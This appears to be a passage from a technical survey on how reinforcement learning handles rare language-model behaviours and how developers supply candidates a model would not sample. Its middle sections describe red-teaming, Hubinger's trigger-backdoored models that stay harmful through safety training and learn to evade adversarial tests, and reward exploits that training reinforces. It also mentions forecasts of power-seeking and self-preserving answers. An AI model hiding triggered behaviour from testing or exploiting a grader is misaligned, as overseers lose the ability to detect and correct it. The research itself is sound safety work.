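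| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with a harmful response among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even an accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, it would wrongly flag 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's errors were rarer than this, at least on Olmo's responses. The judge's error rate could still differ between models, which could explain some of the difference in their results.

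Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled from that version, and weighted each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful response 20% of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. About 100 of 500 samples would contain the response, each with a weight of 0.0005. Adding those weights and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. In their tests, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method can find a rare harmful response and estimate its probability, but it doesn't make the model less likely to give it.

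### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test prompt they measure the probability that the model shows the harmful behaviour. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit the curve

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

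where Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. C and k are constants that they estimate from those ten prompts. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harmful-response probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 at least 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore reveal the risk of a prompt that produces harm 10% of the time, even if no response in the test was harmful.

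Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many responses. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

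In a smaller test that used whole sampled responses instead of a fixed sentence, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its responses. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended conversation.

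These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. They also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas a billion uses would be a million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows how the forecasts can fail when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. It applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. The method can therefore forecast unlikely responses only for the kinds of prompt that the test contains.

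### Behaviour that training reduces but doesn't remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring out a rare behaviour however rare it is. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

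Before the model processes a prompt, the bad part has weight α. Sentences in the prompt that are more probable under the bad part than under the other part increase this weight, just as evidence for a hypothesis raises its odds. If κ is the average log ratio of the bad part's probability to the other part's for such a sentence, each sentence multiplies the bad part's odds by about exp(κ).

With α at one in a million and κ at 5, the bad part's weight rises to about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Making α 1,000 times smaller would add only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt needed. In general, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of

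$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad level, on a scale from −1 to 1. For an ε of 0.1, this is 3.5 sentences in the example.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the bad part behaves badly after every possible prompt and that each sentence continues to distinguish it from the good part. The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but a small probability of one harmful sentence doesn't guarantee that the model contains a consistently bad part. Training might also teach the model to recover after reading harmful text, and then the theorem might no longer apply.

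Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't separate the model into its two parts, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and put the copy's sentences in the original's prompt. The original's behaviour worsened after about three sentences, which roughly matched the theory. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

They estimated that κ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained model it came from. From this they conjecture that reinforcement learning may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt, though they tested only two behaviours.

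### Red-teaming and hidden triggers

Red-teaming is the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The prompts can come from people, another language model or an automatic search. Red-teaming changes which responses the policy samples without changing the policy. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million on ordinary prompts but 5% on a red-team prompt, a group of 16 responses to the red-team prompt has a 56% chance of containing it. Training on that prompt, which researchers call adversarial training, can then penalise the response directly.

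Zhao and colleagues contrast searching for prompts that produce bad responses with RePULSe, which searches for bad responses to a given prompt. A developer could use both, since even a good red-team prompt may produce its worst response only rarely.

Jones and colleagues point out that the search can find prompts too unusual to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong area. Their forecasts can help choose where to search. In one test, a red team could get many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a stronger one. Choosing by the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* also warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing.

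A hidden trigger is especially hard to find. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue a harmful goal. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it seemed safe in testing but still misbehaved when given the real trigger.

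If the training prompts don't contain the trigger for a harmful behaviour, the policy rarely samples that behaviour, so training has little to penalise. Adversarial training can find prompts that resemble the trigger and penalise the model's response to them. The model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the behaviour or by limiting it to the exact trigger, and both would earn the same reward on the training prompts.

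The researchers introduced such behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that it can survive later training but not that ordinary training produces it. The models are also several generations old, so we can't infer from the result how often current safety training would fail in this way.

### How far a correction spreads

Training may not need to sample a particular harmful response to make it less likely. Harmful responses have features in common, so penalising one can also affect others through the shared parameters. Early in training, when the policy fails often, it samples thousands of different failures. Penalising these could teach it to avoid a whole class of behaviour, including versions it never sampled. If so, counting how often one exact response is sampled greatly underestimates how much training affects it.

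Much of the evidence suggests that corrections carry over to prompts that weren't used in training. Safety training can hardly have covered every harmful request, yet four of the five models that Angell and colleagues tested gave a harmful greedy response to fewer than 2% of the requests. Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on new prompts, using models with 135 million and about one billion parameters. It gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad responses than either ordinary reinforcement learning or a version with the same extra penalty but no second model to find bad responses. Sampling more bad responses therefore made the corrections more effective.

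RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automatic attack that adds a specially chosen string of tokens to the prompt, but that test used only ten prompts. The main test of the larger model drew 10,000 responses from each trained copy, far too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure. It also counted a response as bad only if the reward model gave it a very low score, so it would miss any harmful response that scored higher.

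Even if correcting a common failure makes a related one rarer by the same factor, a lot of harm can remain. Suppose training reduces the common failure from 5% to 0.05% and makes the related failure 100 times rarer too. If the related failure started at one in 10,000, it is now one in a million, and it will still occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To reduce it further, training would need to keep sampling related failures after the common ones had become rare.

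Training can also spread bad behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen and Bruce W., 2026) examines cases in which supervised fine-tuning on data with one narrow flaw makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about which failures would follow from which datasets, and leading models answered poorly when simply asked to predict them. A purpose-built forecasting system identified harmful examples in real training data. Removing those examples improved most models on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether this helped in open-ended conversation. The experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, but they show that developers can't yet reliably predict from reading the data how far a learned behaviour will spread.

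Training is most likely to correct a rare failure if it resembles failures that have already been penalised. Behaviour that depends on a trigger is the hardest to correct, because the network can learn to behave well on every training prompt without changing what it does when the trigger appears.

### When the reward favours a rare bad response

Rarity helps when a response exploits a grader's mistake, because the mistake does not affect training until the policy samples that response. After that, training makes the response more common, so the policy samples it more often and training reinforces it further.

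In the example with two responses, suppose the bad response has a probability of 1%. If its reward is 1 point lower than the other response's, about 50 steps of training reduce its probability to 0.5%. If its reward is mistakenly 1 point higher, about 55 steps raise its probability to 50%. The increase is much larger because each reward makes the response more likely to be sampled and rewarded again, whereas penalties make it rarer and so slow its further decline.

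*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three responses. A response's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable, but the reward also gives credit for an irrelevant feature.

| Response | Base probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

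This reward scores the exploit highest, although it is the worst response. The reward still looks reliable on the base model's responses, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88, because good and mediocre responses make up 98% of the sample and the reward ranks the good ones above the mediocre ones.

Gans uses λ for the weight on the KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under that penalty gives the three responses these probabilities as the penalty weakens.

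| λ | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 77% | Under 0.1% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | Under 0.1% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

True quality improves at first because training replaces mediocre responses with good ones. Once the mediocre responses are almost gone, further reward comes from replacing good responses with the exploit. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice the problem.

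These are the probabilities at the optimum, and training reaches them only if it samples the exploit. At a base probability of 2%, a group of 16 responses has about a 28% chance of containing it. If the base probability were one in a million, the optimal policy would still produce the exploit most of the time under a weak enough penalty, but a training run could easily finish without sampling it.

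That protection can disappear if a longer training run, a higher temperature or a description of the exploit in the model's earlier training data makes the model more likely to sample the exploit. Training could then reinforce the exploit, even though the grader's error has not changed.

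## Ways to supply candidates the model would not sample by itself

A model can fail to sample good solutions, just as it can fail to sample exploits. When it keeps failing, developers can change the model itself before reinforcement learning begins, or they can change the prompt, the order of the tasks, the source of the rollouts, or the rule for what to reward. All of these methods still rely on the base model in some way.

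### Preparing the model first

Supervised fine-tuning can make a solution likely enough to sample, and reinforcement learning can then make it reliable. Qu's 100 mixed examples did this for digit strings, and distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a model's whole pass@k curve.

Further pretraining on relevant text is another option. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had pretrained further on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is scarce in public code. At first the model solved none of the test problems, and only 3% of its programs were valid Q. After GRPO with partial credit for each test passed, 89% of its programs were valid but it still solved only 5% of the problems, so it had mostly learned to write code that runs. The researchers didn't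 compare it with a model that lacked the extra pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much that pretraining contributed.

Training on demonstrations can also make the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human-written solutions to hard maths problems. The model memorised the solutions and then explored too little when it was trained for many passes over the data. With few passes, it could no longer write reliably in either its own style or the style of the solutions. People seldom write out the long trial-and-error reasoning that these models use, and according to the paper, such text is extremely expensive to collect.

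### Worked examples that training withdraws

A developer can leave the model as it is and put help in the prompt. The method that Agashe and colleagues propose, context bootstrapped reinforcement learning (CBRL), has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer builds a bank of solved problems. For each of five puzzle tasks the bank held 20, with reasoning written by GPT-5.2.
2. At each training step, every prompt has a probability p of receiving two of these examples, which appear before the question as earlier turns of the conversation.
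3. The policy writes its responses, the grader scores them, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.
4. The probability p starts at 0.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 by the last step.

The trained model gets no examples during testing. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the puzzles and for the further-pretrained model on Q.

| Task | Base model | Base model with examples | After GRPO | After GRPO with CBRL |
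|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3 | 8.7 | 53.3 | 75.7 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3 | 6.7 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| Spelling words backward | 4.3 | 4.0 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Inferring a rule for number lists | 4.7 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 30.7 |
| Manipulating matrices | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Programming in Q | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 26.3 |

A small improvement in the starting success rate can matter a lot. Raising it from 1.3% to 8.7% increases the chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one success from 10% to 52%. But this can't fully explain why the examples help, because they lowered the base model's score on number lists and training with them still helped.

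CBRL was less reliable with RLOO. It raised word sorting from 20% to 67%, but matrix manipulation fell from 8.7% to 1.7% and the number-list task also got slightly worse. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples didn't suit those two tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with the GRPO results, where examples helped on both.

Training on a response sampled with examples in the prompt makes that response more likely when the examples are present. Because the model uses the same parameters with and without the examples, the response may also become more likely without them. Gradually removing the examples during training lets researchers check whether it does. The method relies on the base model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

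### Partial solutions

Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution. Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. For each problem, they took a human-written solution, tried openings of several lengths, and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts contained only the problem, and the other half added the opening and an instruction to continue from it. The opening serves only as context, and the model trains only on what it writes itself.

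A made-up example shows why this might help with the original problem. Suppose the model finds the key idea once in 200 attempts and completes the solution from there once in 50, so it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt supplies the key idea, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing a success. Once training has raised the chance of completing the solution to one half, the model will solve the original problem once in 400 attempts, and ordinary training will sometimes sample a success to learn from.

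The model also has to reach a similar point by itself. Qu and colleagues think this happens because reasoning models revisit earlier steps, so a response that starts from the borrowed opening often reworks part of it. To test this, they told the model not to restate or recompute anything in the opening. It then did better on prompts with the opening and worse on prompts without it, as expected if their explanation is right.

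With POPE, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. On two recent maths competitions, the best scores were 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model. The method requires a correct solution to every hard problem and a base model that can follow an argument it would not have started by itself.

### The answer as a hint

Shi and colleagues propose a method for cases where the developer has only the final answer. A copy of the model is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The policy then attempts the problem without help. At each token of that attempt, training moves the policy's predictions towards those of the copy, which has the successful reasoning in its prompt. The copy's parameters slowly follow the policy's, so both improve together.

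This worked on Arrow Maze, the puzzle where GRPO had made no progress in 16 hours. On a set of chemistry questions, the method averaged 82.9% and GRPO 73.9%, but GRPO was about 2 points better when only the best of 16 responses counted, so the denser feedback seems to have made the responses somewhat less varied.

Shi and colleagues also tried putting another model's reasoning in the copy's prompt. On biology questions, this method reached 50% after one hour, compared with 31% for GRPO. After ten hours it had reached 57%, while GRPO had reached 68%.

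Putting the answer in the prompt makes the grader less useful, since the model can reason badly and still copy the answer at the end. The method also depends on the base model being able to explain an answer it could not find on its own.

### Easy tasks before hard ones

A curriculum changes which prompts the policy sees at each stage. The earlier experiments with invented tasks showed that training on moderately long problems can make longer ones solvable. The results are less clear-cut for competition maths.

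*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a curriculum with three rounds. In each round, the researchers first draw up to 256 responses per problem and record when the first correct one appears. They then choose ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that are slightly too hard for it, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them. Finally, they run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes enough solvable problems to provide a training signal. If the model still can't solve most problems, they extend the range to include easier ones.

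They measured pass@k for 1 to 256 attempts, before and after training. Average pass@1 over two AIME exams and MATH500 rose for all five models. The table shows average pass@256 in percent and the number of test problems each model gained and lost under the curriculum.

| Model | Base | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 53 | 5 |
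| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 39 | 6 |

The models gained 226 problems and lost 38, whereas Wu and colleagues found the reverse pattern after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the method also uses the stronger model's solutions, so we can't credit the gain to the order of the tasks alone.

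Some of the baselines are also suspiciously low. The base version of the DeepSeek model scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem and 17% with 256. DeepSeek reports 86% for the same model and exam with one attempt. A limit on response length that cut off the model's reasoning could explain the difference. Qu and colleagues warn that a short limit makes easy problems look hard, and that a model can learn to solve them in training just by making its reasoning more compact. If that happened here, part of the rise in pass@256 does not reflect new problem-solving ability.

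Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems to the training set can limit progress on hard ones. They trained on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that the base model solved about 30% of the time. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first than when training on them alone, but levelled off lower. Mixing in problems with a 60% success rate instead gave even worse results.

The exact gradient gives a possible reason. In the simple two-response model with a pass-or-fail reward, the push on a correct response is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on the problem. This is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and 0.001 at 0.1%, so the push on parameters that both problems share is 210 times stronger from the easy problem. In an experiment that paired a hard problem with an easy one, an easy problem on a similar topic slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an equally easy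 but unrelated problem slowed it greatly. As with the factory puzzles in DELTA, the similarity between tasks matters more than their difficulty.

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) address the opposite problem, prompts that the policy always solves. While they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 maths problems, the share of problems for which every sampled response was correct rose to about 75%. They made harder problems by joining easy ones. If the answer to one problem is 7 and the next contains the number 1, the combined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The combined problem has the same final answer as the second problem, so the grader needs no new solutions. Training on single problems, then pairs, then triples raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME to 37.9%, compared with 23.3% for ordinary GRPO. The method relies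 on the base model already being able to solve the parts, and does little for a problem the model always fails.

### Borrowed rollouts and importance weights

A more direct approach is to put someone else's solution among the candidates. The difficulty is that policy-gradient algorithms average over the policy's own responses. If the responses come from another distribution μ, such as a stronger model, importance weights correct the average:

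$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, g(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[g(y)\right]$$

Here g(y) is a response's contribution to the gradient. The weight π(y)/μ(y) reduces the influence of responses that are more likely under μ than under the policy. PPO's probability ratio is such a weight, and it stays close to 1 because the policy being trained is only a few updates ahead of the version that sampled the responses.

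If the other model is very different from the policy, the weights become extreme. In the four-response toy example, the policy gives the best response, D, once in 10,000 draws and the mediocre A 70% of the time. Suppose a stronger model gives D half the time and A once in 1,000 draws. A D borrowed from that model then has a weight of 0.0002, and a borrowed A has a weight of 700. Most batches would hardly change the policy, but when one contained an A, that response would dominate the update. Long responses make this worse, because the weight of a response is a product over its tokens. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token, in random directions, the weight of a 1,000-token response will commonly be around 20 or 1/20.

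Exact weights also keep learning from D slow. On average, they reproduce the gradient that the policy's own samples would give, and D's contribution to that gradient is tiny. Borrowing D puts it in the batch, but to learn from it quickly, training has to give it more weight than the formula allows.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which puts one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 in each group with seven responses from the policy. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The policy therefore imitates DeepSeek-R1 most when its own responses fail. If all seven fail, DeepSeek-R1's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero.

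To compute the weights, Yan and colleagues set the stronger model's probability to 1 for every token, partly because the two models can divide text into tokens differently. The weight is then the policy's own probability for the token. This avoids enormous weights, but gives very little weight to the unfamiliar tokens that the policy most needs to learn. In the first experiments, the policy reinforced the borrowed tokens that already had high probability, and its responses quickly became less varied, so they replaced the weight w with w/(w + 0.1). The table compares the resulting push on the logit of a borrowed token when the advantage is 1 with that of supervised fine-tuning.

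| Policy's probability for the token | Supervised fine-tuning | LUFFY, plain weight | LUFFY, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

The adjustment makes the gradient on very unlikely tokens about ten times stronger, but still only a hundredth as strong as in supervised fine-tuning. LUFFY learns fastest from tokens to which the policy assigns low but not extremely low probability, so what it can learn still depends largely on the base model.

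Across six maths benchmarks, LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier reinforcement learning methods. It could also train Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems where on-policy training failed. It required about 45,000 verified DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Qu and colleagues found that adding human-written solutions as rollouts destabilised training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes GVPO, a relative of GRPO that can train on another model's responses without importance weights or clipping.

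### Borrowing only a few tokens

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) borrows much less text. The researchers trained a base model with DAPO, then started again from the same base model, using the trained model as a guide. In each group of 16 responses, the policy generated 15 alone. In the other, the guide checked every token and replaced it if the policy gave it more than about 1.65 times the probability that the guide did.

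The guide replaced fewer than 4% of tokens, and over 70% of the assisted responses were correct. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a trained model's choices at about 4% of positions account for most of its advantage. Training kept assisted responses only when they were correct and stopped using the guide after 60 steps.

Weighting each token separately doesn't work well here. Replacing one token changes the context for every later token, so even tokens the policy chose itself no longer come from its ordinary distribution. The researchers instead gave the whole response one weight. Its denominator mixes the probabilities of the response under the policy and the guide, in proportion to the share of tokens replaced. This approximation had a modest effect. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised average pass@1 on three maths benchmarks from 42.8% to 43.3% and left pass@16 at 62.4%.

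DAPO alone scored 40.6% and 59.4% on the same two measures. But the new method needs a complete DAPO run before it starts, so a fairer comparison would give DAPO the same total computation. The guide also came from the same base model through ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can pass on what the model learned in that run but adds no outside knowledge.

### Sampling more widely

Raising the temperature is easy to try. In the four-response toy example, a temperature of 2 would raise D's probability from 0.01% to 0.6%. But a higher temperature also makes errors more likely at every token. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and at each step the model chooses between a right token with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.05. The model would produce the solution 0.6% of the time at temperature 1, but only about once in a billion attempts at temperature 2.

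Qu and colleagues tried to encourage variety during training on their hard problems by using an entropy bonus with a KL penalty and, separately, a looser upper clipping limit. Neither method made noticeably more problems solvable than ordinary GRPO. In both cases, the policy's entropy grew until its choices were close to random.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

Another idea is to reward a set of k attempts if any of them succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the set succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to

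$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k at 8, this value is 0.06 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 7.9 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Ordinary training gives both a value of 1. The objective therefore shifts training towards hard problems and away from perfecting easy ones.

Training on pass@k still can't teach the model anything from a set in which every attempt fails. Qu and colleagues found that increasing k lowered both pass@1 and pass@8 on their hard problems, partly because failed attempts also receive credit when another attempt in the set succeeds, which weakens the contrast between right and wrong responses.

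Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead ask the model for several different answers in one response and reward the number that are correct. This changes what the policy samples, because it conditions the second answer on the first and on the instruction to give a different one. On medical cases where several diagnoses may be reasonable, a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times produced 0.62 correct diagnoses per set of three. The new method produced 0.79 and used about 40% fewer tokens.

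The accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. It was also 42% when Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, so the request for a list may have caused the drop, rather than the training. On programming problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. In both cases, training rewards the policy only for alternatives it can already generate when prompted for more.

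### Exploration bonuses in online DPO

Xie and colleagues (2024) extended online DPO with a term that deliberately moves the policy away from familiar responses. Their method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The next policy is the one that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

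where the first term is the DPO loss on all the pairs collected so far, ỹ_i are the responses that came from the reference model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The second term falls when the policy gives those responses less probability, so the policy must give more to something else. The DPO loss stops it from abandoning responses that have won their comparisons.

In the toy, the DPO loss doesn't depend on D's logit until D appears in a pair. The bonus does, and its gradient always pushes that logit up. Fully minimising the loss with the bonus would therefore make D common enough to sample, and a judge could then compare it with the others. A single gradient step has almost no effect, since each reference response raises D's logit by only α times D's probability, or 0.0001α. The bonus also pushes up the logit of every other untried response, regardless of quality, so the policy has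 to sample the bad ones before it can rule them out.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets close to the best policy with a reasonable number of comparisons, even if the base model has poor coverage. The number depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the responses favoured by the policies in the family. This guarantee helps when the policies are related enough that one comparison can rule out many bad responses.

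The proof assumes that each round finds the exact minimum, which may be very hard, so the theorem guarantees nothing about large networks trained with ordinary gradient steps. Foster and colleagues also showed that a method can need few comparisons and still need many samples. In a preliminary evaluation, XPO did need less preference data than versions of DPO without the bonus. XPO takes its reference responses from the base model and uses the network's structure to choose which other responses to explore.

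### Better replies to harmful requests

Preference training can also lack good candidates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Anthropic's early work on assistants. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more harmful one. This was a good way to find the model's weaknesses, but the conversations got worse as they went on, and beyond the first turn the model never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

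The researchers had in mind a reply that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They called this "hostage negotiation". A plain refusal was much easier to learn and already scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness data, so training did little to push the model toward anything better. The resulting model was hard to provoke but not very helpful.

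As a partial fix, they included more ordinary requests for help in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst. This choice would give clearer guidance, but if both replies are flat refusals, the comparison still doesn't include a thoughtful alternative.

Better models can supply better pairs. Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and policy roughly every week, and used the latest policies to produce new replies for comparison. Because reinforcement learning made each policy's replies less varied, they used several versions at once. In a controlled test on helpfulness, they trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the early models and another on the same number from a mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers preferred the second. Each round still depends on what the current policies can sample, so it may take many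 rounds to reach a very different kind of reply.

People can also write the missing replies. A developer can use them for supervised fine-tuning, or pair them with the model's own replies and train on the pairs with DPO. This method depends least on the base model, but human-written replies aren't always better. When Anthropic hired professional writers to compose good assistant conversations, crowdworkers preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Those conversations were not attempts to provoke harm, so the result doesn't show whether the writers or the model would respond better to a harmful request.

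Critique and revision gets new candidates from the model itself. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and then rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. Suppose the model gives a thoughtful reply once in 10,000 attempts when it answers directly, but once in ten after reading a criticism of its first draft. Ten revisions will produce one thoughtful reply on average, and fine-tuning can make such replies common enough to appear in the comparisons used for later preference training.

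Like hints and partial solutions, the extra text in the prompt makes the base model more likely to write responses that it can produce but otherwise rarely would. This works only if the model can identify what is wrong with its first answer and write a better one.
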